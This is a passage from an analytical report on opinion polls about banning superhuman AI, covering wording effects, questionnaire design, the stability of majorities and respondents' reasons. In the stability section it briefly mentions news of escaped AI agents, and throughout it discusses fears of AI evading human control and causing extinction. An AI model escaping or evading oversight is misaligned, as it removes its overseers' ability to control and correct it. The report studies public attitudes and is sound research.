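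An experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, makes it less likely that the human-sounding verb was responsible. Americans recruited on Prolific were randomly assigned reading packets about either large language models or recommendation systems. One version of each packet used anthropomorphic language, which attributes human abilities to a machine. For example, it referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The two versions were otherwise the same in substance, and the packets were seven or eight pages long.

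Participants answered questions before and after reading, including some on whether humans might lose control of AI. The researchers analysed 815 responses from people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right. Human-sounding language had little or no immediate effect. Views changed substantially in a fifth group of 97 people, who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including one that compared its power to that of nuclear weapons.

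Hou and colleagues found that several pages of human-sounding prose about AI barely changed readers' opinions, so a single verb in a poll question probably won't either. A phrase like "evading human control" may still matter, because it describes a danger. However, the study did not ask about bans, and Hou and colleagues leave open whether years of exposure to human-sounding language would change opinions.

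*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a study of attitudes to AI applications already in use, recommends that researchers systematically vary the definitions they give. It warns that people who express concern about AI may be imagining far more autonomous machines than the ones now in use. Pollsters could vary definitions of superhuman AI in the same way, since some respondents may make the opposite mistake and think of a chatbot.

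### Forbidding and not allowing

In the best-known experiment on question wording, published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of a sample, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" He asked the other half the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Saying no to "allow" should mean the same as saying yes to "forbid", but 75% would not allow the speeches and only 54% would forbid them. Frankovic recounts these results in *Forbid Or Allow?*.

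*Investigating Variation in Replicability* gives lower percentages for the same experiment, 62% and 46%. The two accounts agree if the higher figures leave out people with no opinion, who would have been about 17% of one group (1 − 62/75) and 15% of the other (1 − 46/54). In that case, the gap was 16 points among everyone Rugg asked and 21 among those with an opinion.

Later researchers found gaps of very different sizes. The table includes two experiments from the 1989 General Social Survey that Frankovic cites.

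| Subject | Would forbid (%) | Would not allow (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy (Rugg) | 54 | 75 | 21 |
| Marriage between black and white people (1989) | 19 | 32 | 13 |
| Speech by an admitted communist (1989) | 34 | 35 | 1 |

In New Zealand the same year, 13% agreed that the law should allow speeches promoting racism, while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. Schuman and Presser repeated the forbid/allow test in the United States in the 1970s, and others did so in West Germany, the Netherlands and Flanders. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* describes a project that retested 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples. The forbid/allow effect reappeared and was larger than in Rugg's study, although its size varied substantially between samples.

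Frankovic, then director of surveys at CBS News, considered double-digit differences like Rugg's unusual. *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), a review of all forbid/allow research since 1940, found a large average effect but also huge variation, so the effect's direction is much easier to predict than its size.

Rugg's own explanation was that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. In *Not Forbidding Isn't Allowing*, Hippler and Schwarz proposed that people who are indifferent to something say no to both questions because they don't want to forbid it, but don't want to endorse it by saying the authorities should allow it either. Answers from a random sample of 720 adults in a West German industrial city fitted this account, and so did the results of the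 Flemish study, *The Forbid-Not Allow Asymmetry*.

A related idea is that "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" both sound extreme, which puts off people with moderate views. After ten experiments, Holleman (*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, 2006) concluded that this was only part of the explanation, and that answers to "allow" questions also have vaguer meanings than answers to "forbid" questions. Holleman judged both verbs equally valid for measuring an attitude, but found "allow" questions a less uniform measure.

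### "Ban" and "should not be developed"

"Ban" and "prohibit" mean "forbid". "Should not be developed" is closer to "not allow", and it is milder because a person can agree with it without wanting a law. The research therefore implies that fewer people will support a ban on superhuman AI than will say it should not be developed.

If indifference causes the gap, it should be wide for superhuman AI, since many people had no view before the poll. It should be narrower if the cause is concern for civil liberties, because a ban on building superhuman AI would restrict only a few companies and laboratories.

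Past results give a rough range for the size of this effect. In Rugg's experiment, 46% of people with an opinion would not forbid the speeches, but nearly half of that group (21 points) apparently would not allow them either. The equivalent share was about 16% for interracial marriage (13 ÷ 81) and under 2% for the communist's speech (1 ÷ 66). If 60% support a ban on superhuman AI and 20% oppose it, applying these shares means that between zero and nine points' worth of opponents would also say the law should not allow it. The total giving that answer would be between 60% and 69%, before counting any undecided people who took a side.

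Polls on AI don't consistently fit the prediction that fewer people will support a ban than will oppose the technology in milder wording. In Britain, 60% supported prohibiting smarter-than-human AI in 2025, while 51% had called trying to create a superintelligence a bad idea the year before. In the United States in September 2026, 68% supported a package that included a permanent ban, and 58% opposed companies building the technology. Both differences contradict the prediction. The 2023 results fit it, since 63% of voters wanted regulation to prevent superintelligence and probably 50% to 57% of adults agreed with a ban.

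Other features of the polls easily explain these reversals. Public First had many neutral answers, and the Data for Progress question included a pause. In the Sentience Institute's item, the word "banning" should lower support, while the agree/disagree format should raise it. Wording effects may also differ between countries, so an American result may not hold in Britain. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, attribute one such difference to cultural values.

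### A model questionnaire

Five questions could separate most of the positions that existing polls merge. Respondents would all first read the same short description: "Some companies are trying to build AI that would greatly exceed the best humans at almost every intellectual task. This would go well beyond the AI products people use today."

1. Before today, how much had you heard about this? *A lot; a little; nothing.*
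2. Which is closest to your view? *Nobody should ever build this AI; developers should build it only after showing that people can control it; developers should be free to build it now; no opinion.*
3. What should the law do? *Forbid building it permanently; forbid building it until independent scientists agree that people can control it; allow it under compulsory safety standards; allow it with no special rules; no opinion.* Which would be your second choice?
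4. Suppose most independent scientists came to agree that people could control this AI. Should anyone build it then? *Yes; no; no opinion.*
5. Suppose other countries refused to forbid it. Should this country forbid it anyway? *Yes; no; no opinion.*

Question 1 would let analysts report separately on people who were hearing about the subject for the first time. The other questions all offer a "no opinion" option, which Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), a summary of Schuman and Presser's work, recommends for anyone who wants to measure informed opinion.

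Comparing questions 2 and 3 would show how many people disapprove of superhuman AI but do not want a law against it. The second choice in question 3 would distinguish voters who most want a ban from those who prefer safety standards but would settle for a ban. The AI Policy Institute's 63% included both groups.

Question 4 tests whether the conditions people state are their real ones. Some who ask for proof of control in question 2 may still say no once they have it, which would mean their real objection is something else. Others may say "never" but accept superhuman AI once scientists agree, which would mean that by "never" they meant "not under present conditions". Answers to question 5 would show how much support for a national ban depends on other countries joining in.

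The questionnaire could also include a forbid/allow experiment. A random half of respondents would read "never allow" and "not allow until" in question 3 instead of the two answers that begin with "forbid". The pollster should reverse the order of the answers for a random half, because Kalton and Schuman report a slight tendency to favour the first item on a written list.

The experiment would need a large sample. For a difference of d between two halves with n people each, and percentages near 50, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting it is

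n = 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a five-point difference between two question wordings requires about 1,570 people per wording, before allowing for weighting. The AI Policy Institute's published margin of error implies a design effect of 1.85, which raises the requirement to about 2,900 people per wording, or 5,800 in total. With the same allowance for weighting, a gap as large as Rugg's 21 points would require only about 165 people per wording.

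## How stable the majorities are

A majority for restraint can be stable in three senses. The overall percentage may stay the same from one poll to the next, individual people may give the same answers when polled again, and those answers may hold up against an argument or new information. One kind of stability doesn't guarantee another, since the percentage can stay level while individuals change their minds, if as many move in one direction as in the other. Researchers have tested all three kinds for opinions on AI in general, but hardly at all for opinions on superhuman AI.

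### Repeated questions

Pollsters have rarely repeated a question on banning superhuman AI word for word. ControlAI got a result of 60% in Britain three times, but from three different questions. The Sentience Institute has asked repeatedly about a ban, but on sentient AI. The closest thing to a trend comes from the AI Policy Institute, which has asked people to choose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation. Its two results for the ban in 2026 were a point apart, but they came from different populations.

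Our World in Data, a research website, notes that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI is rare. One of the few series it follows is YouGov's twice-yearly question on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, which measures what people expect rather than what they want.

Better trend data exist for opinion on AI in general. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) tracks whether Americans think AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports answers to a similar question about society, with "equal amounts" as a third option. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) repeats a question on confidence in government regulation, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys taken four months apart.

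| Poll | Answer | Results (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44 (Apr 2025), 55 (Mar 2026), 53 (Sep 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69 (Apr 2025), 74 (Mar 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40 (2023), 31 (2025), 39 (2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI | 62 (2024), 67 (2026) |
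| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65 (Feb–Mar 2026), 68 (Jun–Jul 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centres in their area | 49 (Feb–Mar 2026), 61 (Jun–Jul 2026) |

In the Quinnipiac series, the share expecting more harm rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in 2026, while the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. Undecided people making up their minds could account for some of the rise but not all. Among those with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%. People didn't report feeling better informed. The share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI was 47% in 2025 and 45% in 2026.

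The figure hardly moved between March and September 2026, despite news that summer about escaped AI agents and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic. That is some evidence of stability, but a question about daily life may not measure fears of catastrophe well. The September Quinnipiac University Poll also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but there is no earlier result to compare this with.

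Gallup's longer series shows a sharp turn against AI since 2025 but almost no change since 2023. The Quinnipiac series began in April 2025, so its first reading may have been taken when opinion was unusually favourable.

If support for a ban moves as much as these general attitudes do, it could swing by about ten points within a year. A swing that size would not overturn a majority of 60% to 20%, but it might overturn one in the low fifties. The Sentience Institute's 2023 result would be in the low fifties if many respondents had no opinion.

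Opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months, far more than chance would produce. Over the same period, the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Opinion on local data centres can evidently change much faster than opinion on regulation, so a trend in one is a poor guide to the other.

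### Level totals and moving parties

In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest was 46% in both late 2024 and August 2026. But confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans.

Pew Research Center found a similar swap. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The most obvious explanation is that a Republican replaced a Democrat as president in January 2025. Many people seem to have been judging the administration more than the technology.

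Support for regulation has so far been less partisan. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation in 2026. But confidence in AI was also once less divided, or at least divided the other way. Nobody has tested what would happen to support for a ban on superhuman AI if one party adopted it and the other campaigned against it.

### Single readings that look like a trend

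Three polls in 2026 asked Americans about the pace of AI. In February, 63% told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly. In May, 71% said in an Economist/YouGov poll that AI development was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In late September, the figure was 64% in the AP-NORC poll, according to Labow.

Each pollster used its own wording and its own panel, so the higher figure in May doesn't show that alarm peaked then and later subsided. Even the similarity between the February and September figures results partly from the answer options. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds. Without the unsure, Pew's figure is 75% (63 ÷ 84) and AP-NORC's is 65%, so the same two polls could illustrate a level trend or a ten-point fall, depending on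 whether the unsure are counted.

Two polls from 2025 covered systems closer to superhuman AI. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it. Two months later, 64% supported a pause in the Future of Life Institute survey, though the systems and conditions were different. Finding about two-thirds support on two different questions makes it less likely that either result was a fluke, but it can't show whether support was rising or falling.

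### Asking the same people again

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, is the classic warning that individual answers can be unstable. It used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance, even though national percentages changed little.

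On the most remote issue, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people's answers four years apart were about as similar as their answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have been less similar. Converse concluded that a small group had firm views on that issue and everyone else answered more or less at random.

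His account gives a simple way to interpret the correlation between two rounds of interviews. Suppose a share p of respondents always repeat their answers, while the rest pick afresh each time, with the same average and spread. Then

correlation between the two rounds = p

The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 members of a probability-based panel in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The correlation between their answers in the two rounds was 0.64 on whether AI's impact on the United States would be positive or negative, and 0.55 on support for local data centres. Under Converse's model, about a third of people were guessing about AI's impact (1 − 0.64 = 0.36). The real share without a settled view may be higher, because the calculation apparently leaves out about 150 people who were unsure in at least one round.

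Christopher Achen's 1975 objection to Converse is a good objection to this reading too. He argued that vague questions also produce unstable answers, even from people with firm attitudes. Someone who consistently dislikes AI may choose "somewhat negative" in March and "very negative" in June. The Annenberg panel supports Achen, because the correlation was only 0.66 even for how often people had used AI in the past month, which hardly anyone needs to invent an opinion to answer. Some people had really changed their habits, but an attitude that is almost as consistent as reported behaviour is fairly solid.

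Superhuman AI is a more remote subject than AI's effect on the country, so pseudo-opinions are more likely. In an extreme case, reported in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion when the interviewer did not offer "no opinion" as an answer.

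Bishop's group found that these answers were not purely random, because general dispositions partly explained who gave them. This matters for polls on a ban because random answers make a majority look smaller, while answers based on a general mood can make it look larger. Suppose 60% of respondents support a ban, 40% oppose it, and 36% of all respondents have no real view. If that 36% choose at random, they contribute 18 points of the support, and people with real views favour the ban by 66% to 34% (42 ÷ 64). If three-quarters of them instead support the ban because they distrust technology companies, they contribute 27 points, and support among people with real views is only 52% (33 ÷ 64).

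In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 74% of respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some of the support for a ban on superhuman AI therefore probably reflects a general suspicion of the industry. That suspicion can last for years, but it might lead people to support a milder law just as readily.

No pollster appears to have published results from asking the same people twice whether anyone should build superhuman AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center kept 93% of its spring respondents for its summer survey, so adding one question to each round of a panel like that could show whether people change their answers.

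### After hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation takes respondents through what it calls a policymaking simulation. They read a briefing, rate strong arguments for and against a proposal, and then give a final answer. Experts on each side of the debate check the text beforehand.

Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024, *Artificial Intelligence*) asked 3,610 registered voters to consider a treaty on large-scale AI. They told the voters that some experts feared highly intelligent, autonomous systems could escape human control and cause massive harm, while others thought this fear unrealistic. Signatories would have to ensure that people could always shut such systems down, and an international agency would inspect their projects. Majorities of both parties found the arguments on each side convincing. In the end, 77% favoured the treaty, including 71% of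 Republicans and 84% of Democrats.

The 77% supported a treaty to regulate powerful AI, not to ban it. The programme didn't measure opinion before people read the arguments, so the result can't show how many changed their views, or in which direction. It does show that a large majority of people who have just read the case against international control of powerful AI can support it.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,202 adults, left out the treaty on large-scale AI but gives more detail on how people responded to objections. It presented five arguments for and five against requiring AI systems to pass a test before companies or agencies use them for decisions such as loans and hiring. The objection that convinced the most people, 69%, was that federal officials would insert their own bias into the tests. Yet 79% favoured the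 proposal, so at least 48% (69 + 79 − 100) found that objection convincing and still wanted the tests.

The 79% majority was a little less firm than it looks. When respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, 70% gave it more than 5, and another 15% called it "just tolerable". The final question also had no "not sure" option. Among people who took a side in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, average support for federal oversight was also about 79% (68 ÷ 86). The proposals were different, so the exact match is a coincidence, but there is no sign here that ordinary polls find majorities for regulation only because respondents haven't heard the objections.

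Support was also fairly steady between the two Maryland surveys. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), support for testing before use went from 81% to 79%, and support for government audits went from 77% to 78%. The parties again moved in opposite directions, with Republican support for testing rising from 76% to 84% and Democratic support falling from 88% to 81%. However, the 2024 survey covered registered voters, while the 2025 survey covered all adults.

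The closest parallel to a ban on superhuman AI was a treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, which would also forbid a technology that rivals might develop anyway. One argument against it was that rivals might do so and that such weapons could reduce civilian deaths, and 60% found this convincing. Support for the treaty was 74%, down from 81% the year before. A majority for prohibition can therefore persist despite the argument about rivals. A majority for banning superhuman AI would be harder to maintain, because the technology's supporters can promise voters cures and prosperity, whereas few people expect to benefit personally from autonomous weapons.

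### An evening at Harvard

In a small study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after an event they led at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

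About 180 people came, and the 89 who completed both surveys estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 (61%) not changing. The median went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates how persuasive the event was, because a median in broad bands moves a whole band when the middle person crosses a boundary.

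Across all 89 people, the less someone had heard about the subject beforehand, the more the event changed their estimates. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them, but the group is too small for that result to mean much.

The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on a book about extinction, so they were not typical members of the public. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection, and that people may have felt pressure to report more concern after listening to Soares. They had no comparison group, did not check whether the change lasted, and did not ask about a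 ban.

Even so, the study suggests that opinions on this subject are easier to change among people who are new to it, as most voters are. Those opinions would not necessarily move towards greater concern, since an equally skilled speaker with the opposite view might have moved the newcomers the other way. No one has published an experiment that tests this.

### When slower progress is the price

Some poll questions mention a possible drawback of regulation. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans thought the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents favored keeping the rules.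 Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American technological leadership and so had no obvious reason to want this result.

The Quinnipiac University Poll got a similar result in September 2026, when 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" and 9% were opposed.

Slower development is a weak test of commitment, however, because roughly two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast and would see a slowdown as a benefit of regulation. A tougher question would name a harm they care about, such as a delayed cancer treatment or a lost military advantage. Losing the lead in AI might well matter to them, since 79% of Gallup's respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup also asked about maintaining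 rules, which is easier to support than a new prohibition.

Far fewer people favor a halt than favor safety standards, which have near-unanimous support. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do and offered four answers, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

### Party, age and sex

Majorities in most groups support regulation, but the groups differ in how strongly they feel and in which counterarguments might persuade them. The table uses the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey and a June survey described in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026).

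| View | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Aged 18–29 (%) | Aged 65 and over (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 58 | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 36 | 41 | 47 | 30 |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 54 | 34 | 26 | 56 |

The majorities are most likely to lose support among Republicans. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 76% of Democrats, Labow reports. That 54% is a narrow majority, and the argument about staying ahead of China appeals to the same voters.

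The age pattern has changed since 2023, when older people supported a six-month pause more than young people did. Young adults are now the most pessimistic. In Gallup's series, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Yet young and old hardly differ on whether the government has done too little. Older people seem to want regulation for reasons other than pessimism about AI. More than half of them place a high value on American leadership, so a campaign that presented a ban as surrender to China might reduce support for it more among them than among the young.

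Women have been consistently more wary of AI than men. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly, and women had also been more in favour of the 2023 pause. In the 2025 Maryland survey, however, men were more supportive of all six proposals after reading the arguments. For example, 83% of men and 76% of women favoured testing AI systems before use. The gaps are small and come from one sample, but they are a reason not to assume that the more worried group will always support the stricter policy.

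### How much voters care

A majority that cares little about an issue gives politicians little reason to act. AI looks like a high priority in most polls. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In May, registered voters told Fox News that regulating AI was urgent and ranked safeguards ahead of innovation.

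Such ratings require no trade-offs, because a respondent can call every item on a list very important. About as many people in the AP-NORC poll gave the same rating to protecting workers, and half gave it to promoting innovation. Voters did not have to weigh AI against inflation, health care or immigration in either question. A better measure is how many people mention AI when asked an open-ended question about the country's most important problem.

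More people worry about humans misusing AI than about losing control of it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI doing so. A ban on superhuman AI would address both to some extent, but voters worried about fraud or surveillance may care more about laws on existing systems.

Data centres have become an issue in several major election races, according to Fortune, and 44% of adults strongly opposed new ones in their area by summer 2026, up from 31% in the spring. Superhuman AI has no such local presence. Voters also have little reason yet to choose a party for its position on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. If the parties took opposite sides on a ban, many people would form a strong opinion on it for the first time, and some would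 adopt their party's position.

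## What the answers say about accepting being surpassed

People may oppose building superhuman AI for different reasons. Some think it is dangerous, and others distrust the companies or governments that would control it. A third group may think no machine should outrank humans, even one that is safe and responsibly controlled. Only this third group objects to the idea of being surpassed. The others could change their minds if engineers made the AI safe or if someone they trusted took charge.

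The signatories of the 2025 statement whom Hardin quotes raise all of these objections. Stuart Russell asks only for "adequate safety measures". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains that big technology companies want to "make zillions of dollars serving ads". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls creating superintelligent machines "unacceptably dangerous and immoral", so proof of safety might not satisfy him. Poll respondents can also object for a mix of reasons, but a single answer for or against building does not show which ones.

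### The reasons respondents rated

In the Future of Life Institute survey of October 2025, respondents rated six risks as reasons not to develop superhuman AI. The table shows the share who called each one a good reason, among all adults and among those who scored high or low on the test of AI knowledge. Bryson Gillette did not sort the risks by type of objection, so the types in the last column are only a rough match.

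| Reason not to build | All (%) | High scorers (%) | Low scorers (%) | Closest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential human extinction | 66 | 79 | 48 | Danger |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66 | 77 | 52 | Danger |
| Replacing human decision-making | 65 | 75 | 49 | Any of the three |
| Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65 | 75 | 48 | Wrong people in control |
| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64 | 75 | 52 | Danger |
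| Transformed society and values | 61 | 66 | 50 | Danger or outranking |

The Future of Life Institute named "replacement" and "extinction" as the top reasons, but the ratings are too close to support a ranking. When the same n people rate two reasons, and a share d of them approve of one but not the other, the margin of error on the difference is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(d / n)

If 20% of people chose exactly one of the two reasons being compared, the margin of error on the gap between those reasons is ±2.0 points for a sample of 2,000, before any allowance for weighting. The top five reasons are all within two points of each other. Only the reason about transformed society and values, five points below extinction, is clearly lower.

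The poll cannot show which objection matters most, even with a bigger sample, because respondents could approve of every reason on the list. Someone who fears only extinction can still agree that concentrated power is a good reason for restraint. At least 31% of adults accepted both extinction and the replacement of human decision-making as good reasons (66 + 65 − 100), and the real overlap was probably much larger. Transformer reports that a majority chose the strongest answer, "very good reason", for extinction and for loss of control. Those fears were evidently intense, but a pollster would have to make people choose one objection to rank them.

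Among the reasons, people who scored high on the knowledge test rated extinction 13 points above transformed society and values, while low scorers' ratings were all within four points of each other. This is weak evidence that people who know more about AI care more about danger than about a changed way of life, though the test may have favoured people who were worried about AI.

The scale may also have confused people. Twenty-three percent of adults called potential extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have thought the risk imaginary, but others probably meant that extinction itself would be bad. The other five risks had nearly the same share of "bad" answers, so this misreading would have lowered all six ratings together and made them look more alike.

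Of the reasons not to build superhuman AI, replacing human decision-making sounds closest to being outranked, but people could object to it because they expect machines to decide badly, because they expect companies to rule through the machines, or because they think humans should decide even if machines would do it better. It was also not decisive for many respondents. 65% of adults called it a good reason not to build superhuman AI, but only 30% said that nobody should ever build it, so at least 35% accepted the reason without ruling out superhuman AI forever.

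Most people also rated solving major scientific challenges (67%) and creating abundance (66%) as good reasons to build superhuman AI. At least 33% of adults therefore accepted both the scientific case for building it and the risk of extinction as a case against (67 + 66 − 100 = 33). Their final answers depended on how they weighed the two, which the ratings do not measure.

### "Never" and "only once it is safe"

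The answers about how developers should proceed are more informative. Anyone who thinks no machine should ever exceed humans would have to answer "never" to be consistent. If respondents meant what they said, at most 30% of adults hold that view, because 30% chose "never".

The true share could be much lower. People who would welcome a safe superhuman machine, but think nobody could prove one safe, would also say "never". So might people who worry about concentrated power, because proof of safety doesn't change who owns the system, and no answer made public control a condition. In principle, those two groups could account for the whole 30%.

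The 34% who wanted confirmation of control and safety first appear to accept being surpassed, but only conditionally. People can be surpassed in ability without giving up authority. Computers, for example, have beaten the best human chess players for decades without gaining any power over them. A machine that outperformed people at everything would meet this group's condition if it still obeyed them, but not if it governed them. Many of the 34% may therefore be quite relaxed about a cleverer machine but firmly opposed to one that is in charge.

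Later polling suggests that this combination is common. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), a February 2026 poll of likely voters, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI and choose whether to delegate decisions to it. Fewer, 69%, agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until there was scientific consensus and strong public support. The gap was wider for strong agreement, at 67% for human control and 45% for the prohibition, and more voters were unsure about the prohibition (24%) than about human control (14%).

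Those were agree/disagree items, which tend to inflate support. But respondents also preferred human control by 77% to 11% over a statement that AI should run with more independence because "speed and scale matter". In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the February poll, voters favored the statement that AI should "serve people, not replace them" by 80% to 10%. That result is harder to interpret because the statement also promised privacy rights, protection for children and accountability for companies, and a voter could have chosen it for any of those.

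Political philosophers have given reasons to refuse rule by a machine even if it rules well. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies the work of John Rawls, who held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse, and that any use of that power needs reasons they can all follow. A superhuman system whose reasoning nobody could follow would fail that test however good its decisions were. Thomas Christiano adds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise.

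*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even an AI that could predict every consequence of its actions would have to favour some values over others, and so would settle disagreements that a democracy deliberately leaves open. Better forecasting doesn't answer this objection, because people can agree on every forecast and still disagree about what to value.

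These are arguments against being governed by superhuman AI, not against a system that designs drugs or proves theorems and leaves people to decide what to do with the results. Someone persuaded by them could reasonably answer "only once it is safe" if "controlled" meant controlled by citizens and not just by the company that built it.

### From matching humans to exceeding them

The share of adults answering "never" was 17% for expert-level AI and 30% for superhuman AI. This difference is the best sign that exceeding humans matters in itself, because expert-level AI would already be autonomous and could already take skilled jobs and make its owners powerful. At least 13% of adults (30 − 17) ruled out superhuman AI for ever but not expert-level AI. One explanation is that they could accept machines as equals but not as superiors.

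The rival explanation is that superhuman AI merely seemed riskier to respondents. The survey's wording encouraged that impression. Respondents read that critics warned of "significant risks" from expert-level AI but "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. The description of superhuman AI mentioned outmanoeuvring human organisations and planning military campaigns, and only its list of risks included extinction.

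The ratings are weak evidence against this explanation. The average share calling a risk a good reason not to build rose only slightly, from 62% for expert-level AI to 65% for superhuman AI, while the average for benefits fell from 68% to 60%. But the ratings measure how many people accept a risk as a reason, so someone who already accepted loss of control as a reason could not show that it now worried them more. The lists of benefits also differed, and the only benefit on both, competing with other countries, barely changed, from 60% to 59%.

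In the poll, 83% of respondents said curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but only 58% said "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to develop superhuman AI. The difference may reflect something other than fear. Some respondents probably thought the second goal impossible. Others may have been uneasy about a world without death, an objection to changing human life that has little to do with how intelligent machines become.

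Experiments show that people sometimes, but not always, see more intelligent AI as more dangerous. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) tested whether people assume that a smarter machine is also more moral. A pilot study randomly assigned 331 British participants to read either that experts expected AI to become far more intelligent than any human, or that experts thought it would never match human intelligence. On average, the first group rated AI as more dangerous (5.08 compared with 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7). They also trusted it more (3.80 compared with 3.26).

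In a second pilot, with 374 participants, the intelligent machine was a fictional system that had identified a promising vaccine in minutes. Its danger rating was slightly lower than that of an unimpressive version of the same system (4.07 compared with 4.39), though the evidence for this difference was weak. Its trust rating was much higher (4.63 compared with 3.10). People seem to judge a superior machine partly by what it is for. A survey description that mentions military campaigns may therefore produce more refusals than one about medicine, even if both machines surpass human ability by the same amount.

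The British YouGov poll of December 2023, which covered three levels of AI intelligence, also favours the risk explanation. The share of people comfortable with AI was 10 points lower for human-level AI than for AI less intelligent than the average person, and a further 11 points lower for AI above human level. If people's objection were to being overtaken, the second drop should have been much larger than the first.

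Risk probably explains most of the rise in "never", though some of the 13% may still object to being surpassed. A pollster could test this by asking whether a superhuman AI should exist if independent scientists had shown it to be safe and an elected body controlled it. Tegmark (2017) did something similar in *Superintelligence survey*, asking separately whether people wanted superintelligence and who should control it if it arrived. But his survey was open to anyone who found it online, so its 14,866 participants do not represent the public.

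### Machines that feel

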